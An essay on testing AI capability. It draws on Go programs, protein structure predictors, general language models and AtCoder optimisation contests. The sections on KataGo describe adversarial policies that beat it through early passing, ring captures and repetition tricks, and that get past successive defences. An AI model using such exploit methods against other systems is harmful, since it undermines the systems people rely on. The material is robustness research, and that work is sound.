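Most proteins have relatives in other species, with similar sequences and usually similar shapes. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one must often be matched by a mutation in the other for the protein to keep working. Amino acids that change together across many relatives are therefore likely to be neighbours in the fold, even when far apart along the chain. *Starting at Go* explains that prediction programs find these pairs in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with the related sequences in rows and matching positions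 in columns. They can also start from a template, the known structure of a relative.

*Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* outlines the two main parts of AlphaFold 2. The Evoformer works out evolutionary and spatial relationships between the amino acids, and the structure module positions them in three dimensions. The system then feeds its output back in three times to refine the result.

AlphaFold 2 depended on an enormous human contribution, little of which came from DeepMind. Biologists had spent decades measuring structures and reading genomes, and other researchers had worked out that correlated mutations reveal contacts within a protein. The computing was cheap by comparison. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. Because the system relies on data from related proteins, it is also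 unclear how much of the physics of folding it has learned. Other researchers have tested this by altering the proteins.

### CASP after AlphaFold 2

CASP15 in 2022 brought a large improvement for complexes, in which several proteins fit together. CASP16 in 2024 suggested a plateau. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the folding of single protein units nearly solved, because at least one entrant found the right fold for every target. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room left for improvement in the backbone. The original task has therefore run out of headroom in less than a decade. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, reports that most of the relatively successful entries used some version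 of AlphaFold.

The organisers aimed CASP17, in 2026, at problems where deep learning had disappointed, such as predicting how antibodies bind their targets and problems involving proteins with few known relatives, including many from viruses. Couteiral blames the slowdown on dependence on correlated mutations. The difficulty with proteins that have few known relatives fits this explanation, because there is little evolutionary data in which to find such mutations.

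The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. The Tianjin centre supplied the information, and a first place doesn't measure how accurate the winning predictions were. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best candidate. This is a sensible way to win the contest, but it makes the system even more specialised than AlphaFold 2.

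Other successors have aimed to cover more proteins. DeepMind had already published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, and in May 2026 *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) described an open atlas with many more, from a system called ESMFold2.

### Hassabis's three conditions

In his Nobel lecture, Demis Hassabis (2024), who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, listed three things that make a problem suitable for AI: a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He presented these as a guide to choosing problems, but they also describe the tasks at which a specialist system is likely to succeed, so a tester looking for general capability should be wary of them.

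| Condition | Go | Protein structure | Making a program faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast search space | about 10^170 positions | every shape the chain could take | every program that does the same job |
| Clear objective | winning | closeness to the measured structure | running time, with correct output |
| Data or simulator | expert games, or the rules themselves | solved structures and related sequences | a computer that runs each version |

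Open-ended optimisation meets all three conditions when the evaluator is fast. Hassabis has described AlphaGo and AlphaZero to the Academy of Achievement as "optimization programs", which receive a goal and find their own path to it through an immense space. Go also has headroom, so headroom doesn't set the optimisation task apart either. Nobody knows perfect play in Go, and the 100–0 result showed how much room there was above the best human players, but a specialised program used that room without becoming more general.

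Go and programming still differ in how a system gets started. A game of Go between two random players always ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from at the start. Its opponent improved at the same pace, so the games never became hopeless or trivial. Random text, however, almost never makes a working program, and if every attempt fails, the evaluator gives them all the same score, which provides nothing to learn from.

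To make progress, the system must already know a good deal about programming, or people must narrow its search, for example to the order of a few fixed instructions. Working from broad knowledge of code is more impressive than searching a space that people have narrowed, even if both produce the same program. The final running time doesn't show which method the system used, so a tester has to look at what people supplied.

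The third condition, a fast simulator, can also fail. Someone trying to improve the training of a large AI model has a clear objective and a vast space of possibilities to search, but may wait weeks to find out whether one idea worked. Slow optimisation tasks like this look like better tests of general capability than those scored instantly, although they are far more expensive to run.

### General methods in narrow systems

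The discussion so far treats AlphaGo and its successors as products. Another reading is that the important result was the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had the clearest argument about this reading within days of the AlphaGo Zero announcement.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubted it because he expected AI to need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which different companies would develop and sell to one another. Yudkowsky expected a few good algorithms to matter much more.

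In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program played without centuries of human Go knowledge and had still become stronger. Its design was simple, and one laboratory had built it without a market of suppliers. Progress had also been faster than Yudkowsky expected, and he admitted he had lost money betting against it. He claimed that people could learn about the importance and generality of algorithms before anyone built a general system. He did not claim that the program was generally intelligent or that it improved its own design, which were the main subjects of the old debate.

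Hanson replied that the best evidence on whether strong, broad systems need to be complex is how complex existing ones are, arguably including the human brain. He thought one capable program's reliance on mainly one simple tool was hardly evidence either way, because the question was how many tools a broad system would need.

Hanson seems right about AlphaGo Zero taken alone, because one narrow system is weak evidence about broad ones. Two months later, AlphaZero shifted the evidence somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view, since the same simple tool also worked for chess and shogi.

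The general language models of the following years are better evidence, and they don't fully support either man. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, judges that Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, because the most advanced systems don't need it. That supports his view on simple methods. But those systems became broad by training on an immense amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero didn't use, mattered a great deal outside Go.

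DeepMind describes more continuity between AlphaGo and its later work. Hassabis says the win in Seoul convinced him that the technology was ready for science, and proteins were the first application. He calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design because it combines language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also sees AlphaGo's influence in the Gemini models, which reached gold-medal standard in 2025, and in AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms.

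The link to AlphaGo is convincing for AlphaProof. It is looser for AlphaFold, which did not use self-play or tree search. Go and protein structure prediction mainly shared a kind of problem and a laboratory that knew how to pick it. DeepMind's researchers also made the transfer themselves, by seeing that an idea from one field might work in another and building a new system around it. The record from AlphaGo to AlphaProof is good evidence that some methods are widely useful, but it would be a mistake to credit any one system with that breadth. Hassabis himself calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and says fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that can connect different subjects.

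He also proposes a more demanding sign of creativity than move 37, writing that a truly creative system would have to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go. This would be a better sign than playing Go well, partly because the task fails his second condition. No formula measures elegance, so an engineer can't simply run a search for it. That also makes the task awkward to use as a test, because people would need to play the game for years before they could tell whether it was deep, and they might still disagree.

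### Today's general models at Go

The breadth of a language model that can also write essays and repair software is less in doubt than AlphaGo's. If such a model played superb Go without special preparation, it would be adding Go to the many other things it can do. To interpret the result, a tester has to know whether the model chose the moves itself, learned from Go-specific training, or passed the position to a Go program.

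There seems to be no published match between one of the strongest general models of late 2026 and a top Go program. The best available comparison is indirect and uses an older model. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) trained language models on Go and tested their choice of moves. The trained models were nearly 2.6 times as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from early 2025, and slightly more accurate than a network built to imitate human players of the highest amateur and professional rank. They also kept their performance on general benchmarks. This suggests that the older general models were weak at Go because they lacked training in it, and that a model can learn Go without losing its other abilities. However, choosing good individual moves is easier than winning a whole game against an opponent that exploits every mistake.

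*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), an example of the third case, connected a language model to KataGo, a leading Go program, to predict human players' moves. KataGo itself was left unchanged. After training on only 8,000 positions, the combined system correctly predicted 48% of moves by mid-level amateurs and 50% by strong ones, about the same as a version of KataGo built to predict human moves. When the language model received KataGo's preferred moves as text instead of a direct link to its internal state, the figures fell to 36% and 39%. The language model evidently learned to use KataGo's knowledge of Go, which is a useful ability but different from having that knowledge itself.

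### Today's general models at protein structure

There is much more evidence on proteins, and it is very recent. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the CASP16 targets to 12 coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and barred them from using any other neural network. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 without them. Scores in the twenties usually mean that the overall fold is wrong.

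The agents came close to AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of the specialist system, when the databases held the structure of a close relative. When a search found no relative to copy from, they scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3. They also had no good way to check their work. Zheng and colleagues found that standard physics-based scoring software was barely more accurate than guessing when it had to pick the better of an agent's two attempts. Program optimisation is much easier to check, because timing two versions reliably shows which is faster.

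Even so, it is remarkable that a general agent gets more than half marks on a task that defeated specialists for decades, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that people have underestimated such agents. However, many of the CASP16 structures have become public since the blind trial in 2024, so the test is no longer blind for a model trained in 2026.

*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) looked for broader preparation. Tu gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. The latest Claude models could predict it, but not when he shuffled the sequence. Fable 5.2 did better than every open specialist model he tried, and the ability persisted on 56 proteins first made public in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models showed no sign of this ability. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained Claude on large numbers of protein sequences.

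Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins the way a human expert would, and watched its reasoning for signs of memory. He attributes the models' success to recall. The models cannot have memorised the sequences of Tu's unpublished proteins, which counts against the crudest version of that view. They may well have memorised patterns common to whole families of proteins, but AlphaFold has too. These findings do mean that protein folding is no longer an unfamiliar task for the models. A general model that has practised on proteins is still general, but its score on them no longer indicates how it would handle a task its developers had not prepared it for.

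Other researchers have openly given language models such practice. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught a chat model to predict protein structures from its own internal states about as accurately as SimpleFold, a dedicated system. They then taught it to answer questions about what the proteins do.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, asked whether training on protein folding improves performance on unrelated tasks. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on 1,000 proteins, using questions such as whether two amino acids touch. Its average over ten tests of spatial, scientific and general reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, with gains on all ten. Training on shuffled answers lowered the average slightly, and training on answers computed from a random shape raised it by only 0.9 points, so the real structures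 contributed something. A similar experiment with a model from Google's Gemma family found no gain. The transfer in the first model was real but small, and a gain of about three points would hardly justify treating skill at folding as a sign of general skill.

The most publicised results come from protein design, a neighbouring task in which the system proposes a new protein to do a job, such as binding to a target. In August 2026 Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running many existing specialist models. Claude's instructions, about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) long, covered which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust.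 Horsman considers the coordination the real achievement, which seems fair, though people supplied much of the know-how as well as the tools.

OpenAI had its models do more of the work themselves. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), the models designed protein shapes by reasoning and writing general-purpose code. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. iFeng's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that specialist models had supplied the amino-acid sequences for those designs and chosen which ones to test. It compares the result with the 19% that RFdiffusion, a specialist model, achieved in its original paper, though the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. On a computer-scored benchmark for building a protein around a required feature, an internal OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion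 by 43.7% to 27.8%. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the models remain weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for.

A general model can also improve the specialist tools. The agent in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) searched for better ways to arrange the related sequences that go into a structure predictor, without changing the predictor. In September, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reported that an internal general-purpose model had rewritten the code of more than 30 biology models in under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on average. That job required more knowledge of how programs run than of how proteins fold, and the model was scored only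 on the time each program took.

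## Experiments that alter the Go position or the protein

A contest score measures how well a system handles the contest's kind of input, but not why it does well. AlphaFold's accuracy might come from having learned something like the physics of folding or from recognising resemblances to the structures it trained on, and either would produce much the same results on ordinary proteins. To distinguish between such explanations, researchers give a system with superhuman scores inputs that differ from its training data but follow the same underlying principles. The rules of Go still apply in bizarre positions, and positive charges still repel each other in a mutated protein. A system whose skill rests on these principles should therefore still perform well.

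### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but the opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, to learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it had no access to the network's weights. Because an untrained network would have lost almost every game to the full program, Wang and colleagues started the opponent against early versions of KataGo, moved it on to later ones as it began to win, and then let KataGo search more deeply.

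The first strategy the opponent found was to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

A new opponent, trained against the patched program, exploits a weakness that is harder to dismiss as a technicality. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. Against KataGo with 4,096 search passes per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million passes, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the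 estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

The opponent beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the opponent's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs the same way.

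The contest was arguably unfair, because the opponent could practise endlessly against KataGo, which never learned from its defeats. A human champion who forgot every game might also have exploitable habits. This is a reasonable defence of KataGo for having some weakness, but it is less convincing for this particular one, because a stronger player can easily explain to a novice how to avoid it.

### Three defences and new attacks

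KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 passes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether any natural defence would hold. They first tested the KataGo developers' own defence, which by then had run much longer and covered more positions. A new opponent beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search passes, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. It used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where a rule against repetition then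 stopped KataGo from recapturing. Another opponent used larger rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 search passes.

The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each new defender usually beat every attacker it had already met. But the last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 passes. A separate attacker, trained outside the arms race with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% at 512 passes.

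For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed KataGo's type of neural network. The original type was designed for images and builds up patterns from neighbouring points. They replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new system played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so the network design is probably not the cause. They suspect the cause is self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

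With these defences, KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on, but not what they have in common with new ones. To a person, the variants look nearly the same and are about equally easy to defend against. In Chollet's terms, KataGo needed a great deal of experience to learn very little. Tseng and colleagues' tests seem to be the latest published, so it is unclear whether the KataGo of late 2026 still has the weakness.

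### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins can take two distinct shapes, often in response to a change in temperature or to another molecule, whereas most structure prediction assumes that one sequence has one structure. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, collected 92 proteins for which laboratories had measured both shapes. They reasoned that AlphaFold should find both if it had learned the energies that hold proteins together.

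The researchers made more than 280,000 predictions for 92 proteins that each have two known shapes, using several versions of AlphaFold 2 and with AlphaFold 3. They counted a protein as a success if at least one prediction resembled each shape. Together the programs found both shapes for 32 proteins, or 35%, although most of these structures were probably in their training data. AlphaFold 3 alone found both for seven. For seven other proteins whose second shape was probably not in the training data, about 280,000 more predictions produced both shapes for only one. That rate is lower, but with seven proteins the difference could easily be due to chance.

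Stronger evidence for memorisation comes from a bacterial protein called RfaH. The end of its chain forms a bundle of helices when the protein is at rest and a sheet when it is active. In the laboratory, this end piece folds into the sheet on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of the piece alone, without the related sequences from which it normally infers contacts. All 25 predictions were the helix bundle, which is wrong for the isolated piece. Since AlphaFold 2 had no related sequences to derive the bundle from, the natural explanation is that it had stored the bundle during training.

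Schafer and Porter (2024) followed this up in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* by testing CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on fewer known structures, on eight fold-switching proteins. They concluded that the training set accounts for some of AlphaFold 2's successes with second shapes.

Chakravarty and colleagues accept that better ways of sampling predictions may find more of the missing shapes, and a later method did find one they had missed. They point out that a related protein with that shape was probably in the training data, which would make the success less impressive as physics but no less useful to a biologist.

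### Ruined binding sites

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the structure of the protein and the small molecule together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models by ruining the pocket. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, in three different ways. In a further test, they kept the pocket intact but replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with a positively charged one, which the positively charged pocket should repel.

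To get a physics-based prediction, they simulated the forces between the atoms and measured how often the molecule stayed in its pocket.

| Change | Time bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket, in roughly the right position |
| Contact points replaced by the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP still in the pocket |
| Contact points replaced by a bulky, water-repelling one | 0% | two left ATP in the pocket, two moved it but kept it close |
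| Contact points replaced by dissimilar ones | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |
| Tail of ATP given a charge of +3 | 0% | two moved the molecule partly out, two hardly moved it |

The second row is weak evidence against the models, because the simulated molecule often stayed in the emptied pocket too. The next two rows are much stronger evidence. In several of those predictions, atoms of the protein and the ATP overlapped, which is physically impossible.

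The training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the pocket changes on a MEK1 complex that was not in the data. Three of the four models again left the molecule almost exactly where it had been, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. For each way they disrupted the pocket, more than half of the placements that had been correct beforehand stayed the same.

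The models did better when the molecule itself changed gradually. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time, which removed its ability to form the bonds that hold it in place. In simulation, the bound share fell from 91% to 81% after one addition and to 6% after two. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket at the first addition, which was arguably too early. AlphaFold 3 moved it out step by step, and Boltz-1 kept it near the pocket throughout.

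Masters and colleagues suggest that the models fail on altered pockets because most of their input stays the same. Changing 11 amino acids is unlikely to change which related sequences and known structures a model finds.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) went much further in altering the protein. They replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing substitutions that should wreck the structure, such as a large water-loving amino acid in place of a small water-repelling one. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, just above the usual threshold for a trustworthy prediction. Results were similar for proteins with and without close relatives in the training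 data.

Nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown, and Feldman and colleagues allow that some proteins may tolerate the smaller changes. It is hard to believe that most would tolerate the larger ones. ESMFold, which predicts from a single sequence without using related sequences, changed its predictions much sooner. But it is less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on ordinary proteins, and nobody knows whether its changed predictions are right.

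KataGo and the protein models failed in a similar way. After a case lost the feature that made it familiar, each still produced the output that would have suited the familiar version, usually with high confidence.

### What AlphaFold was built to do

A defender of AlphaFold could reply that its job was to predict the structures of natural proteins, whose binding pockets are not filled with 11 copies of the same bulky amino acid. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* calls it "not surprising" that AlphaFold 2 on standard settings tends to miss second folds, since such models assume one structure per sequence. Feldman and colleagues also defend AlphaFold 3 for stable natural proteins, and note that the training data contain almost no proteins destabilised by mutations.

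For natural proteins, a model that leaves out some physics can still outperform one built on physics. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 places 93.2% of molecules correctly on a standard benchmark when given the binding pocket. Masters and colleagues put a traditional physics-based program at about 60%. AlphaFold 3 is therefore the better choice for predicting where a molecule sits in a natural protein, although overlap between the benchmark and the training data may inflate its score. Using it to predict how a mutation affects a drug's binding calls for much more caution.

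Newer models have fixed some of the faults. According to *AlphaFold3*, a review of the model's uses, AlphaFold 2 often predicted one implausible coiled shape with high confidence when researchers gave it artificial, repetitive sequences. AlphaFold 3 did so less often and with less confidence. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that Boltz-2, a successor to one of the models Masters and colleagues tested, is more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on recent complexes and has an option that steers predictions towards physically plausible geometry. That option should reduce impossible shapes, but a molecule with plausible geometry can still be placed in a pocket that would repel it. Models have improved less at predicting second folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026,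 finds that current models still tend to predict a single shape.

These replies are good defences of AlphaFold as a tool. But anyone who makes them also concedes the point that matters for capability tests: an excellent score on natural proteins was not evidence of skill on altered ones, even though the same physics governs both.

### Blind spots in general systems

A blind spot does not prove that a system lacks general capability, because people have blind spots too. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions that need no specialist knowledge, nine non-specialists averaged only 83.7%. The claim on the SimpleBench site that this score beat every model tested is now crossed out.

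The best comparison for today's general models is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam makes models look less reliable than they would on easy questions chosen at random.

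Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family. They were consistently right in an average of 85.8% of families, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. For the weakest model, the share of families it got right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right consistently.

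Random mistakes would account for much of the drop for the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. So the figures look more like occasional slips than like KataGo's weakness, which a prepared opponent could exploit in nearly every game. The slips were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text and symbols.

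GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at so many unrelated tasks that nobody would conclude from a miscounted mug that it is a specialist system. General and specialist systems are both likely to have some blind spot, so finding one hardly changes the odds that a system is general rather than specialist. It does show the limits of a particular skill, which an average score hides.

Testers can alter open-ended optimisation tasks in the same way, but they have to choose what to alter. Suppose a system has made a program run faster on one type of chip. Running the finished program on another chip tests only the program. To test the system itself, the tester has to give it the new chip and ask it to optimise again, without letting its developers adjust anything in between.

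## Scored contests in algorithm optimisation

Programmers have long held contests that resemble the new-chip test. The organisers publish a new optimisation problem, each contestant writes a program for it, and the program with the best score wins. Most other programming contests work differently. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, each problem has an intended solution and programs earn points only for correct answers. In an optimisation contest, a valid answer is usually easy to produce, and contestants spend hours or days improving it.

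The Japanese company AtCoder runs one of the largest series of these contests, the AtCoder Heuristic Contests. A heuristic is a method that finds good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reports that AtCoder holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year, each with a new problem and about 1,000 entrants. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two.

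Contestants can generate as many practice inputs as they like, but hidden inputs decide the ranking. The rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* exclude even the inputs used for the provisional ranking from the final one. This stops anyone from winning with a program that suits only a few particular inputs. It is a milder check than the altered proteins AlphaFold faced, because the hidden inputs are of the same kind as the practice ones.

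### AHC039, from statement to score

The problem for the 39th contest, AHC039, was about fishing. A square sea contains 5,000 mackerel and 5,000 sardines at known positions. The program has to draw a net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as it can. The net must be a single polygon with only horizontal and vertical sides, and its total length must stay under a limit. The score for one sea is

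score = max(0, mackerel inside − sardines inside + 1)

The program gets two seconds of processor time per sea, and its final score is the total over 150 hidden seas. The winner in 2024 scored 566,997, or about 3,780 a sea, which is what a net enclosing 3,900 mackerel and 121 sardines would score.

A common technique for problems like this is simulated annealing. The program starts with a rough net and makes small random changes to it. It keeps every improvement, and it has a probability of e^(−L/T) of keeping a change that loses L points, where T is a "temperature" that falls as time runs out. At a temperature of 10, it keeps a change that loses 5 points about 61% of the time, and at a temperature of 1, less than 1% of the time. The program can therefore give up a decent net early on to reach a better one, and later it only refines the net it has. Most of the contestant's skill goes into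 choosing which changes to allow and making each one fast to evaluate.

Language models now write better programs for this problem than the winner did. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) collected scores from the public leaderboard and added their own runs, in which Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each.

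| Entry | Total score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 16 rounds of refinement | 589,508 |
| Claude Opus 5, 15 sessions, told to prefer bold changes (average of 10 runs) | 571,927 |
| Human winner | 566,997 |
| Claude Opus 5, 15 sessions, no such advice (average of 10 runs) | 550,220 |
| Claude Opus 5, 16 rounds of refinement | 549,790 |
| Claude Opus 5, single attempt | 543,052 |
| Claude Opus 5, 15 sessions, told to prefer small, safe changes (average of 10 runs) | 511,544 |

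GPT-6 Astra beat the human winner by 4%. However, the winner had to devise a method during the contest. Contestants have since published their methods, and the data used to train a model in 2026 may include them. Liang and colleagues checked their task files for leaked answers and recorded no web searches, but these checks can't detect what a model memorised in training.

### ALE-Bench

AtCoder and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, turned 40 past contests into ALE-Bench, a benchmark with the original scoring programs and human rankings. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, the benchmark converts each score into a "performance" value based on where the program would have ranked among the human contestants. The scale runs from 0 to roughly 3,500, and the human average is 1,260.

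Without extended refinement, OpenAI's o3, the best model of spring 2025, averaged 1,044 and did not reach 2,000 on any problem. Imajuku and colleagues then gave four models four hours to refine their programs, and each model's average rose by more than 400 points. The best of the four, o4-mini, averaged 1,520, which would put it in the top 22% of contestants.

AtCoder's own rating formula puts o4-mini higher, in the top 12%, because it rewards high finishes without penalising low ones. People with similar ratings reached 1,600 on 56% of problems, but o4-mini did so on only 33%. It reached 2,400 on 5% of problems, against 4% for those people, but 5% is only two of the 40 problems, so this lead means little. The shortfall at 1,600, 13 problems instead of about 22, is harder to attribute to chance. The model had a few excellent results and many mediocre ones, so a tester who saw only the best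 would have badly overestimated it.

It also did better in short contests (averaging 1,677) than in long ones (1,307). Imajuku and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of attempts. In four hours the model wrote more than 100 programs, while a person in a short contest may explore only a few approaches. Given two weeks, people find more sophisticated solutions, and the models of 2025 struggled to match them.

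### Live contests, 2025 to 2026

In a live contest, an AI system cannot have trained on published solutions to the problems, because none exist yet. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that its system, ALE-Agent, came 21st among more than 1,000 people in one such contest in May 2025.

That July, OpenAI entered a model in AtCoder's annual world final in Tokyo. ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* describes the problem as planning a robot's path on a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked for ten hours without human help and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his margin as about 9.5%.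 The contest administrator, Yoichi Iwata, thought the model was faster at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity".

ALE-Agent won its first contest, AHC058, on 14 December 2025, against 804 people. The task was to plan investments in machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. The system called two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 4,773 times in total over four hours. Sakana AI puts the whole cost at about $1,300.

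Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models because a good solution seemed to need insight from experiments. He found no such insight in the system's logs and thought people had still done better on that part. The system had instead tried a vast number of variations and found a clever form of simulated annealing that he had not anticipated. Although the system won this contest, its results over all its contests would have ranked it 66th among active users.

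In July 2026 OpenAI returned to the world final, now a two-day contest, and won. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

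A day later OpenAI's system also won the final's other division, where programs must give exact answers. It solved all five problems, including two that defeated all 12 human finalists. It solved three problems in the first two hours and the fourth after about three hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, feedback and repeated attempts. Minaiev did not say how much computing power the system used.

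AtCoder restricts contestants' use of generative AI, so the human opponents worked largely without it. The results therefore compare AI systems with unaided experts, not with experts who can use the same models.

### Speedups and how to average them

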